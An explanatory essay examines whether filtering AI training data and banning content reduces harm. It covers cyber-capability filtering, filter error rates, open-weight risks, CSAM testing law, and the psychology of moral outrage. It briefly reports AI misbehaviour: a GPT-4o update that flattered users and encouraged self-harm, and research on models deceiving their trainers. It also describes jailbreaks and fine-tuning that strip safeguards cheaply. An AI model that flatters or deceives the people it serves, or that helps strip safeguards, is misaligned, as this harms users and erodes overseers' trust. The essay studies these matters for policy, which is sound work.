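# Do Training-Data Filters and Content Bans Make AI Less Harmful?

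## What is filtered or banned, and at which stage

AI developers and governments try to keep harmful material out of AI systems in two main ways. Training-data filtering removes material before a model learns from it. Output restrictions stop a trained model from producing certain content, regardless of what it has learned. The targeted material includes weapons instructions, racist abuse and sexual images of children.

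A filter or ban can remove the material it targets and still leave the amount of harm unchanged, or even increase it. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model it planned to let anyone download. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reported that the company had removed cyber-related data from training so as not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the previous Kimi scored 33.3% on the same test and a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7%.

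The filter worked in that it lowered Kimi's score by nine and a half points and put it just below its rival instead of just above, which is roughly what Moonshot said it wanted. It is much less clear whether this makes anyone safer. An attacker can download DeepSeek's model instead, and even the filtered Kimi is far better at attacking software than its predecessor was. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations find vulnerabilities in their own software, and those organisations now get a weaker tool. If the filter hurts defenders more than it hinders attackers, it increases total harm, but benchmark scores can't establish whether it does.

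### From corpus to product

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the development of a general-purpose model into stages, and developers can impose restrictions at nearly all of them.

Developers begin with a corpus, the text, images or sound from which the model will learn, and most training-data filtering happens at this stage. Much of a language model's corpus comes from the public web. Even for the fairly small research models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the main corpus held 409,935,485 documents.

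Pretraining comes next. In this first and largest stage of training, a language model predicts each next fragment of text in the corpus, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. For a leading model this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, sometimes hundreds of thousands. A model learns most of its core knowledge during pretraining, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that such knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. This makes early filtering appealing. The drawback is that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of the run, and then have to pay for another run.

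In post-training, developers turn the pretrained model into something like an assistant. They show it sample answers, have people rate its replies, and reward the kind that rate well. The model also learns to refuse requests at this stage. Refusal restricts what the model outputs, but the knowledge generally stays in the weights, and a cleverly worded request can sometimes bring it out. Some researchers go further and try "unlearning", extra training meant to suppress a particular body of knowledge.

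A developer can apply restrictions both to the pretraining data and in later training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers removed sexual content and unneeded personal data from a pretraining corpus, then gave a copy of the pretrained model a separate round of safety training. They combined what that copy had learned with the abilities of a second copy. They planned to add filters for individual harms later.

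Once the model is in a product, the developer can add classifiers that screen what users type and what the model returns. These are often the same kind of program used to clean training data. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, points out that classifiers in a live product need to be fast, while those used to clean a dataset can be slower and more accurate. After release, a developer who runs the model on its own servers can also watch for misuse and close accounts.

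A finished model can be trained further on a small dataset, which is called fine-tuning. The developer can do this, and so can anyone else who has the weights. People fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, such as drafting legal documents or handling a minority language, but they can also do it to remove a model's refusals or teach it what the developer left out. Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe unintentionally. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators' output became less safe even when they were fine-tuned on only safe data.

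### How a filter sorts documents

Developers use software to filter training data because nobody can read 400 million documents. The simplest filter is a list of words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits filters in common use, including a list of sexual vocabulary that developers applied to C4, a widely used web corpus. The alternative is a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to score each new document. The developer discards documents that score above a chosen threshold. One classifier in the audit was trained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abusive content, so Reddit's bans influenced what the classifier treats as abuse.

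O'Brien and colleagues combined the two methods to filter out dual-use biology, knowledge with both legitimate and dangerous uses. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject, pruned the list to 6,178 terms, and flagged any document that contained two or more. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document. The looser version, which they applied only to a smaller corpus for the last phase of pretraining, used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents and kept nearly half of them. They set the classifier's threshold for removal very low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. The whole procedure added less than 1% to the computation that training required.

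Any threshold produces false positives, which are harmless documents that the filter removes, and false negatives, which are harmful documents that it lets through. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

In a large corpus where few documents are dangerous, even an accurate filter can discard mostly harmless ones. Suppose 400,000 of a corpus's 400 million documents (one in a thousand) are dangerous. A filter that catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would remove 392,000 dangerous documents, miss 8,000, and remove almost 8 million harmless ones. Fewer than one in twenty of the discarded documents would be dangerous. If the developer cut the false-positive rate to 0.2%, the filter would still discard about two harmless documents for each dangerous one. These figures don't establish whether the 8,000 missed documents are enough to teach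 the model the subject.

The word list in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of the main corpus, or about 34.5 million documents. In tests on labelled documents, it flagged about 98% of those it was meant to catch, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were real targets, depending on the test set. That second figure could be quite different on the open web, because the test sets contained many biology papers and a high share of real targets. The list includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", so a page of ordinary medical information might contain two such terms.

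In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) audited their own harm classifier and found many apparent false positives. The classifier graded web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe) and gave 4.7% of them a 3 or above, which the researchers treated as harmful. When Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, regraded 975 of the "severe" documents, it agreed on 2.7% and rated 61% benign. Typical errors were source code, search-engine spam, domain ownership records, and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle chemicals safely. The larger model may have blind spots of its own, and the audit did not measure how many harmful documents the classifier had passed as safe. For their main method, the researchers used the grades to decide which documents should carry a written moral comment, and an unnecessary comment does little harm. Using the same grades to filter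 training data would delete harmless documents.

### Three kinds of material

Results for one kind of harmful material often fail to carry over to another.

Dangerous knowledge covers subjects such as virology and software exploitation. It causes harm when someone acts on it, though most people who read virology papers are trying to cure disease. Filtering suits this kind of knowledge because much of it is in recognisable technical documents, and a model needs a good deal of it to be useful to an attacker.

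Toxic or hateful text can hurt the reader directly. It turns up everywhere, and whether a passage is harmful depends on its context, since a slur may appear in a threat, a novel or a court judgment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. This may be because being offensive takes very little knowledge.

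Photographic child sexual abuse material (CSAM) records a crime against a real child, and each new copy harms the child further, so there is a case for removing it from a corpus whatever the effect on the model. But removing every illegal image doesn't guarantee that a model can't generate synthetic CSAM, which people make wholly or partly with AI, because an image generator can combine things it learned separately. *No Safe Dose* found that generators produced some unsafe pictures even when their training data contained none.

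### Who makes the rules

Most countries make it a crime to possess or share CSAM. Unless the law provides an exception, this can apply to researchers checking a dataset as well as to people seeking out the images (a British Act of 2026 addresses the testing of AI models). Few other kinds of content are restricted this way. Virology papers are legal to own, as is much hateful text in many countries.

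China has a standard for what training data may contain. In October 2026, it also proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities, Baptista reported. The proposed controls apply to what a product can do, so a company might comply without changing its training data.

Most of the remaining restrictions are company policies. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They describe AI risk management as still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to write parts of it into law. Moonshot, for example, can drop its policy whenever it likes, and that policy doesn't apply to DeepSeek.

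### From rule to harm

No matter who makes it, a rule protects people only if it changes what developers do, this changes what models can do, and that in turn changes how people use them in a way that reduces harm.

Each link can fail separately. A developer may ignore the rule or work in a country where it doesn't apply. Even if the developer complies, the model may keep the ability because the filter missed too much or because the model can look the information up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge supplied in the prompt. If the ability does fall, the people who would have misused it may switch to a less restricted tool. This displacement can leave them no less dangerous while legitimate users put up with the weaker model. Finally, a person with good instructions for a weapon still needs materials and skill, and the rule prevents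 nothing if those barriers would have stopped the person anyway. Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold such people back.

Most research concerns the first two links, because a laboratory can train two models and compare their scores. The later links are harder to study because they involve strangers who do not report their plans. Treating a fall in a benchmark score as a fall in harm assumes that the later links held.

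### Why open weights matter

Publishing a model's weights, or parameters, changes how effective each restriction is. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year.

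| Restriction | What becomes of it once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Remains until someone trains the missing material back in |
| Refusal training and unlearning | Fine-tuning can undo it, often quickly |
| Screens on inputs and outputs | Users can simply leave them out |
| Monitoring and account closures | The developer can no longer carry them out |
| Patches and withdrawal | They do not reach copies already on other people's machines |

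This weakens every link in the chain. More people's conduct matters, because anyone who fine-tunes the model becomes a kind of developer, perhaps an anonymous one in another country. The model's abilities can also change after release. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models exist in versions fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. The developer can't see how people use the model and has little power to stop harm once it starts. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

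Filtering seems to compare well with the other restrictions in the table, since it is the only one that doesn't depend on suppressing something the model already knows or on controlling the machine that runs it. Reversing it still takes effort, but perhaps not much. Casper and colleagues warn that even an attack of thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they leave open how hard it would be to obtain the training data.

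Open weights also complicate the comparison used to judge a rule. Bengio and colleagues describe an approach based on "marginal risk", which is how much a release adds to the danger from models and other technologies already available. By that measure, a filtered Kimi that scores below a rival anyone can download may add very little. But they warn that small additions can accumulate over successive releases, and a developer who compares each new model only with the last one on the market may never see a large increase.

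## Four views on keeping harmful material out of AI

People who agree that an AI model shouldn't help anyone build a weapon or produce abuse images still disagree about how to prevent it. Four views come up repeatedly: prevention at source, learn then align, permit with controls, and categorical prohibition. Few people hold only one of them, and some of the researchers below appear under two or three.

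### Prevention at source

The case for prevention starts from the weakness of refusals, which users can get round with a specially worded prompt called a "jailbreak". In a blog post on *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues argue that it would be better if the model contained no dangerous knowledge, because then "even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to be helpful".

Fine-tuning is a further reason to doubt refusals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes the argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. If someone fine-tunes a published model to remove that wrapper, the developer can't recall the weights to restore it, so a developer who plans to publish a model has a particular reason to filter the data before pretraining.

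Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, make a similar case at Anthropic, which keeps its models' weights private. Attempts to make a finished model unlearn something often leave some of it behind or damage other abilities, so the researchers chose to "tackle this risk at its source". Anthropic can also screen what users type, but O'Brien and colleagues expect that some attacks will always get past such screens. They also argue that if a model still fails at a dangerous task after experts have tried hard to retrain it on the subject, that is good evidence that it lacks the ability. A refusal is much weaker evidence, since a cleverer prompt might get a different answer.

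Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, interviewed Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, the nonprofit laboratory that worked on *Deep Ignorance* with the British government's AI Security Institute. Biderman is irritated by the claim, which she associates especially with OpenAI, that training data is too vast for anyone to know what is in it. OpenAI does filter its data. It wrote that it had used filters it built for GPT-4o to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the pretraining data of its open-weight model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering. Biderman complains that they disclose too little about it for outsiders to judge whether it works.

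Child-protection groups apply the same reasoning to images. Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, helped write the "Safety by Design" principles. In April 2024, ten companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to these principles and promised to source their training data responsibly and keep child sexual abuse material out of it. Thorn's reasons are that a model may reproduce abuse images it has learned from and may combine adult sexual content with innocent pictures of children. Thorn's progress report, *Safety by Design* (2025), urged that "safety must be built in now".

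Thorn's second reason extends the filter well beyond illegal images. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that one way to stop a generator from making such combinations is to remove legal adult material from its training data too. Training-data filters tend to expand like this because a model can often produce forbidden material by combining several permitted kinds.

Supporters of prevention admit that it has limits. Besides the problem of information supplied in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues concede that enough retraining would undo a filter. They hope that attackers will struggle to find good material to train on. Their own biology documents and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though these were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. This hope is reasonable if the attacker is a lone amateur, but much less so if the attacker is a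 government with its own scientists. The cost also falls to almost nothing for everybody once one person posts a suitable dataset online.

### Learn, then align

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from the same fact about post-training but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Earlier research had found that safety training bypasses a model's mechanisms for producing toxic text without removing them. Since those mechanisms survive anyway, the researchers suggest giving the model a better grasp of toxicity so that it can recognise toxic text in its own output. They compare the model to people, who often give offence because they don't know all the ways a remark can be offensive.

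Li and colleagues' explanation of how this could work depends on how a neural network stores concepts. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. A language model has many more concepts than that space has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's "entanglement" as its largest overlap with any other concept. They measure overlap as the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so 0 means the directions are perpendicular and 1 means they lie along the same line. They argue that a concept that rarely appears in the training data is likely to end up badly entangled with unrelated, more common ones.

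This matters because developers can make a model less toxic by "steering", which means pushing its internal activity away from the toxicity direction while it generates text. Suppose that direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the one for medical vocabulary. A push of ten units away from toxicity also moves the model eight units away from medicine. If the overlap is only 0.1, the same push moves it one unit away from medicine, and the developer can steer much harder before the model gets noticeably worse at other things. In the small models that Li and colleagues trained, adding some toxic text to the training data made the output less toxic after steering, although it made the unsteered output more toxic.

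They advise that the choice of pretraining data "should be treated as an empirical question" and that developers should judge it by the finished product, rather than add abusive text to every corpus. This seems right. Few people use a model without post-training, so the toxicity of an unfinished model is a poor guide to what users will see.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) put the point more bluntly in *Safety Pretraining*: "Safety is not about censorship." They point to how children learn about violence and injustice, from adults who explain what happened and why it was wrong. So they had a language model rewrite harmful or sensitive web pages. One page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with little more than a caption. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was. A filter might have deleted the page, while the rewrite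 keeps the subject and adds a moral judgement. But rewriting can lose facts too, as the opening lines of this version leave out the town and the year.

Maini and colleagues replaced the worst pages with refusals and moral lessons. They report that a model trained only on the text they had rated safest became somewhat easier to talk into harmful answers. They think this happened because the model had never seen anything unsafe and so hadn't learned how to respond to it.

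Even so, they don't oppose filtering. They built a filter of their own, and they insist that "alignment is *not* unlearning". They compare a model to an onion, where post-training can peel off risks near the surface, but whatever the model absorbed early in pretraining is in the core. This fits the view of Biderman's team.

"Learn, then align" is much less convincing for open-weight models, at least when it relies on steering. The developer steers a model while running it, so anyone who runs a private copy can leave the steering out. They then have a model that was trained on more abusive text and produces more of it. This is less of a problem for the lessons that Maini and colleagues put into pretraining, because those are in the weights.

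### Permit with controls

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, worries that the law stops careful people from testing whether image generators can produce CSAM. The obvious test is to ask a generator for some. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, Pfefferkorn explained that an American tester who does this is technically requesting child pornography, and possesses it if the generator produces it. Companies fear prosecution and bad publicity, and their employees fear prison.

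Testers therefore work "with one hand tied behind their backs", as she told Mithani (2025) in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, while the people who want the images face no such restriction. Because of a ban meant to protect children, a company may release a generator without knowing what it can do.

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a narrow safe harbour, a rule that shields testers from prosecution if they meet certain conditions. It might cover only a particular company's employees and contractors, so that an offender couldn't just claim to be doing research. There is a precedent in computer security. Researchers who found a flaw in someone's system used to have good reason to keep quiet, because prosecutors could charge them with hacking. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy of not charging those who act in good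 faith. The department could issue a similar assurance about CSAM testing without Congress, but Pfefferkorn prefers legislation because the department could withdraw its assurance at any time.

Kale and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, call the restrictions on CSAM "ethical and necessary" but object to their effect on safety research. In the United States, CSAM reporting hotlines are allowed to store the material but not to test whether a generator can produce it. The police are allowed to do both, though they may lack the money or expertise. AI companies have the expertise but, with narrow exceptions, are not allowed to do either. Kale and colleagues want the law to let vetted institutions carry out limited tests under secure conditions.

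The other worry on this side is that a ban would push users to less careful services. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that sexual content is one of the major uses of generative AI, and that she sees no problem with this as long as it involves neither minors nor people who haven't consented. She also described a market of "nudify" apps, which remove the clothes from people in photographs. Most run on an open image model, usually Stable Diffusion 1.5, and many do little to keep out pictures of children. If every reputable company refused to make adult images, some of their customers would presumably turn to services like these. Pfefferkorn's account establishes that the demand and the apps exist, but not how many people a ban would push to the apps.

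Some critics of exceptions fear that offenders will pose as safety staff. Pfefferkorn has also found that some in Congress see a safe harbour as a favour to big technology companies, which they think deserve punishment instead. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *There’s One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, returned to the subject after users of the social network X got Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or less. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post about her article, agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI has much interest in making its model safer. A safe harbour helps companies that want to test but are afraid to, so making companies that don't care run tests would probably take a legal duty.

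### Categorical prohibition

The arguments so far all concern consequences: what an attacker can extract, how a model behaves after training, and where users go. Noah Feldman, a law professor at Harvard, instead makes an argument about ownership in *Comment*, a newspaper column on Grok's fakes. He argues that using someone's picture in this way takes something that belongs to them. "Your image is your property," he writes, and you don't really own it if other people can turn it into something you don't want.

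If he is right, making the picture already wrongs the victim, even if the victim never finds out or the person could have made the same picture with another tool. We don't usually excuse a thief because someone else would have taken the wallet. Displacement to other tools is therefore no objection here, though it is a serious objection to a rule meant to reduce harm.

Feldman would restrict only real photographs and AI images that nobody could tell from photographs. He would fully protect cartoons and leave people free to make memes of politicians and other public figures. His reasoning depends on there being an owner, so it can't justify a ban on pictures of people who don't exist.

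Another argument applies even to wholly synthetic images. In the 1980s Catharine MacKinnon and other feminist critics of pornography argued that it subordinates women in general, including women who never appear in it. One can argue similarly that even an invented sexual image of a child presents children as a class of people who are available for sexual use, and that this degrades all of them. Some people object to racist abuse on the same ground, whether or not it has a particular target. With synthetic images, though, it's harder to say what the degradation consists of if nobody treats any child worse as a result.

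For training data, categorical prohibition sets a stricter standard than prevention at source. Kale and colleagues ask whether removing, for example, 99.9% of the CSAM in a dataset would be enough to stop a generator from learning to produce it. If so, someone who cares only about what the model can do would be satisfied, but someone who thinks that using a picture of a child's abuse wrongs that child would still object to using the remaining 0.1%. Kale and colleagues seem to care about more than the model's abilities, because they recommend that companies ask survivors of abuse what they think of partial cleaning.

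### Harm, offence and morality as grounds for law

Even if something is wrong, it doesn't follow that the state should punish it. Legal philosophers commonly discuss three grounds on which it might.

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), holds that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. This easily justifies a ban on photographic CSAM. It also covers doctored photographs of real children. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that the American appeals courts that have considered such pictures have mostly denied them constitutional protection, because the child suffers distress and a loss of privacy even if nobody touched the child. Wholly invented images are harder to ban on this basis. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that the constitution's free-speech guarantee protects them unless they are obscene.

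A supporter of the harm principle could still back a ban if invented images cause harm indirectly. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff argue in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) that synthetic material may draw people into offending and makes it harder for the police to find real victims. By contrast, the philosophers Moen and Sterri suggested in 2018, before the current image generators existed, that such material might not be inherently harmful where no real child is involved, and could even prevent some abuse by giving people another outlet. They disagree partly about how such material affects people's behaviour, so the harm principle supports a ban only as far as the evidence on those effects does.

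The offence principle allows the state to prohibit conduct that seriously offends other people, even if it does them no harm. Joel Feinberg, who worked it out in most detail in the 1980s, weighed how strong and widespread the offence is, and how easily people can avoid it, against the value of the conduct. Sexual images of children, including drawn or invented ones, disgust nearly everyone, so the principle is a firmer basis for a ban on circulating them. It is a weaker basis for banning a picture that someone makes and keeps on their own computer, because nobody else has to look at it. To cover private possession, one has to count the distress people feel at merely knowing such pictures exist, and on that reasoning a majority could ban almost any private habit it found repellent.

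Legal moralism goes further and allows the state to prohibit conduct just because it is immoral. One form, moral paternalism, would have the law protect people from corrupting their own characters. A legal moralist can easily justify banning private possession, or pictures of children who don't exist. So for fictional material, legal moralism and the offence principle both support a ban better than the harm principle does, though both have problems. American obscenity law is closer to these two principles than to Mill's, and prosecutors are already using it. Pfefferkorn has seen at least half a dozen federal cases over AI images that showed no real child.

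Legal moralism can also be used to justify unjust bans. Its best-known modern defence is a lecture that the English judge Patrick Devlin gave in 1959, in reply to a committee that had recommended legalising private homosexual acts between men. Anyone who relies on the principle now needs a way to tell a real wrong from something that most people merely find disgusting.

### Where the views fit together

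O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile "prevention at source" with "learn, then align". They think Li and Maini are right about "propensities", such as being abusive or trying to comply with any request, because these don't require precise knowledge. They think scientific and engineering facts are different because these are exact and a model learns them from a small share of its training documents. They present this as speculation, but it fits the results on both sides.

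The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a slightly different distinction, between broad domains of knowledge, where filtering seems to work better, and narrower behaviours. The two distinctions differ on a single dangerous fact, such as the one step that makes a recipe work. On O'Brien's account, that fact should be easy to filter out because it is precise, but it is hardly a broad domain.

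Knowledge and conduct can also be hard to separate. A model that has never read about nerve agents might fail to notice that the ingredients in a user's prompt would make one. The developer could try to keep documents that explain why nerve agents are dangerous and remove those that explain how to make them, but many documents do both. Chen and colleagues propose that developers might also remove AI research papers on how a model could deceive the people who train it, in the hope of making models less able and less inclined to do so. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, such a filter is more likely to reduce the ability than the inclination.

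Legal exceptions are easier to combine with the other views. Under Thorn's principles, companies should both clean their training data and test their models. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues describe a technical version of "permit with controls". A company could keep dual-use biology out of a model's training and store it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. A filtered model can still use information it is given, which is a weakness when an attacker supplies that information but would here let the model help a vaccine researcher. The company would need to keep control of the model and the database, so this would do little for open-weight models.

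Categorical prohibition can also allow some exceptions. The law already lets hotlines and the police handle CSAM, and hardly anyone thinks this undermines the ban. Kale and colleagues support strict limits on access, cleaner data and vetted testing together. A test that would itself produce a sexual picture of a real child is a harder case. If making the picture wrongs the child, it does so even in a laboratory, and even if the test might prevent many other pictures. Kale and colleagues call for research on ways to audit a generator without producing an image, for example by stopping before the picture is complete, which would avoid the problem if it worked.

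The views conflict most sharply if the evidence goes against a ban. Ó Ciardha and colleagues call the claim that synthetic material is harmless "extraordinary" and demand extraordinary evidence for it, so evidence could in principle change their minds. They also leave room for research into whether some carefully controlled material, made without any real child's likeness, could help certain people avoid offending. Someone who opposes such material because it degrades children has no reason to change their mind because of the results, however good the study. That position is coherent, but people who hold it shouldn't promote the ban as a way to reduce abuse unless it does.

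### The disputed facts

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts.

- How much effort does it take to put back what a filter removed? If a web search or an afternoon of fine-tuning is enough, prevention at source stops only the least determined attackers.
- Does toxic training text still make later safety training more effective in the much larger models that people actually use? Li and colleagues worked with models of about one billion parameters, and Maini and colleagues with 1.7 billion.
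- Can an image generator that has never seen a sexual picture of a child put one together anyway? If so, how much innocent or legal material would a developer have to remove to prevent it?
- When the law protects testers, do companies find and fix more problems, or do they carry on as before?
- When a mainstream service refuses a request, how many people give up, and how many go to a less careful service?
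- Do synthetic abuse images lead people towards abusing children, keep some of them away from it, or make no difference?
- How much lawful speech and useful knowledge do the filters and bans remove along with their targets? Supporters of categorical prohibition need an answer to this as much as anyone, because a rule against pictures that wrong somebody can easily catch a great many that don't.

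## Judging a rule by its results or by intuition

Evidence about fine-tuning or displacement can settle an argument only between people who judge rules by their effects. An outcome-based evaluation compares the harms and benefits under a rule with those that would have occurred without it. Many people instead rely on intuition-based judgement, in which they judge a rule by how wrong or disgusting the restricted material seems, without estimating the rule's effects.

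Americans have argued about drug law from both results and intuition for decades. MacCoun and Reuter's chapter *Philosophical Underpinnings* includes two quotations that show the contrast. In 1998 the economist Milton Friedman asked how a policy could be moral if it led to widespread corruption and imprisoned so many people. William Bennett, who directed federal drug policy, had written in 1989 that drug use "degrades human character". Bennett could have accepted all of Friedman's facts and still favoured prohibition.

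MacCoun (2012), in *Moral Outrage and Opposition to Harm Reduction*, suggests three questions that help show whether someone is judging a rule by its results or by intuition. Suppose someone opposes giving clean needles to heroin users. Would they still object if new evidence showed that this reduced total harm? Would they object even if it didn't increase drug use? Would they oppose drug use even if it were completely harmless? If they answer yes to all three, their objection doesn't depend on evidence of harm. The same questions work for a ban on synthetic abuse images.

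### Where the verdicts differ

The two methods lead to the same conclusion about photographs of child abuse, since nearly everyone finds them repellent and copying them harms the child. They are more likely to lead to different conclusions when a company makes its image generator refuse every sexual request. Someone who finds sexual pictures disgusting would see this as an obvious improvement, while someone judging by results would first want to know how many customers had moved to "nudify" apps.

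Relying on intuition can also make a rule too lenient. A table of mutations that help a virus spread is unlikely to disgust anyone, but the estimated consequences might justify keeping it out of an open-weight model's training data.

Some intuitions even lead people to oppose bans. In *Norms against voting for coerced reform*, Baron and Jurney (1993) asked people about hypothetical coercive reforms, such as prohibitive laws. Some refused to support reforms they agreed would improve matters. They said the reforms would hurt some group, take away a choice people ought to have, or distribute costs and benefits unfairly.

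### Moral outrage

MacCoun ran three studies of why people object to making risky behaviour safer. He distinguishes "prevalence reduction", which tries to get fewer people to do something, from "harm reduction", which tries to make it less dangerous when they do. For an image generator, refusing all sexual requests is roughly prevalence reduction. Harm reduction might mean allowing sexual pictures of invented adults while blocking those of children and real people.

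In the first study, a 2004 telephone survey, interviewers asked 1,050 Californian adults about heroin, smoking, teenage sex or skateboarding. For heroin, 85% favoured trying to stop people from using it and 50% favoured providing clean needles. For skateboarding, 23% favoured trying to stop it and 86% favoured building parks with safety equipment. Smoking and teenage sex came in between. Support for trying to stop an activity hardly predicted opposition to making it safer (the correlation was −0.06), so many people seem willing to combine the two approaches.

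The second study, in 2005, tried to explain the opposition. Interviewers asked 993 adults whether each of nine words or phrases described a behaviour. People who called it immoral, disgusting, irresponsible or dangerous were more likely to prefer stopping it to making it safer, and "disgusting" was the best single predictor. Calling it common, harmless or nobody else's business did not independently predict that preference.

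MacCoun concludes that opposition to harm reduction comes from moral outrage rather than from any view about managing risk. There is good evidence that disgust plays a part, but weaker evidence that consequences play none. "Dangerous" is one of the four words in his measure of outrage, and someone who calls heroin dangerous may well be thinking of overdoses. In the first study, the more harmful people thought heroin, teenage sex or skateboarding was to those who did it, the more they tended to prefer stopping it. The statistical model in the second study explained only about a third of the variation in people's preferences.

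For the third study, MacCoun wanted a case in which liberals would reject harm reduction. He asked 58 public-policy students at Berkeley, most of them liberal, about either heroin or female genital cutting. An Italian doctor had proposed replacing the cutting with a symbolic prick, under anaesthetic, that drew a drop or two of blood. The students preferred providing clean needles to trying to stop heroin use, but they preferred trying to stop genital cutting to offering the safer version. Their outrage accounted statistically for much of the difference. The group was small, though, and some public opponents of the doctor's plan had said it would amount to tacit approval of the practice, an objection that is partly a prediction about consequences.

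Wylie, Sharma and Gantman (2022), in *Anything that looks like smoking is bad*, separated wrongness from harm more carefully. In four studies with 1,090 participants, people who morally opposed risky sex were less supportive of HIV-preventing medicine, and the same pattern held for gun ownership and gun safety training, and for smoking and e-cigarettes. But the more harmful people thought risky sex or gun ownership was, the more they supported measures to make it safer. In a further test, described in Scientific American's *Changing Perceptions about Harm Can Temper Moral Outrage*, Wylie and Gantman asked whether the behaviour would still be wrong if it did no harm. Some people said it would, and the more strongly they felt this, the less they supported harm reduction. Others objected only because of the harm, and they could support a policy that reduced it.

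People who express the same outrage may be judging by results or by intuition, and it is hard to tell which by asking for their reasons. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes studies in which supporters and opponents of decriminalising sex work both said that harm mattered a great deal to them, but their general concern about harm didn't predict which side they took. Concern for fairness predicted support, and concern for purity predicted opposition. Still, perceived harm may be what makes some things seem immoral. Psychology in Action's *When Health Becomes a Moral Issue* describes five online studies of more than 2,000 American adults, in which people who believed that poor health hurts others were more likely to see smoking or skipping a flu shot as immoral.

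### The creator's intent

When people judge censorship, they also care about what the creator meant. *When Is Digital Censorship Permissible?* (Kim, 2025) reports seven studies of how people think social media companies should decide what to remove. In the first, participants said companies should consider a post's content, its creator's intent and its likely outcome. In the next four, whether people accepted a decision depended partly on how far the company had considered the creator's intent, even when leaving the post up would have bad consequences.

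Kim attributes this to people treating social media as conversation, where we normally make allowances for what a speaker meant. Consistent with this, the last two studies found that people cared less about intent on a professional site such as LinkedIn, and less when a post was public than when its author had shared it only with close friends.

Intent seems to matter less when users themselves decide what to report. In *Moral judgment of objectionable online content*, Vahed, Goanta and colleagues showed 294 social media users in the European Union 66 pictures, each with a note saying whether the person who posted it liked or disliked it. Participants reported 43% of the morally negative pictures, which included violence and racist propaganda, and about 0.25% of the others. The odds of a report were 441 times as high for a negative picture as for a positive one, but only 1.2 times as high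 when the poster liked the picture as when the poster disliked it. However, whether someone liked a picture is weak evidence of their intent in posting it, and a fuller explanation might have had more effect.

Intent is a problem for automated restrictions. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) point out in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* that platform policies often take an author's intent into account, but the models that detect abuse typically don't. A chatbot's developer also faces users who can lie about their intent. If we judge a restriction by its results, intent matters mainly because it helps predict what someone will do. A realistic poison recipe that a novelist requests and publishes is as dangerous as one that a poisoner obtained.

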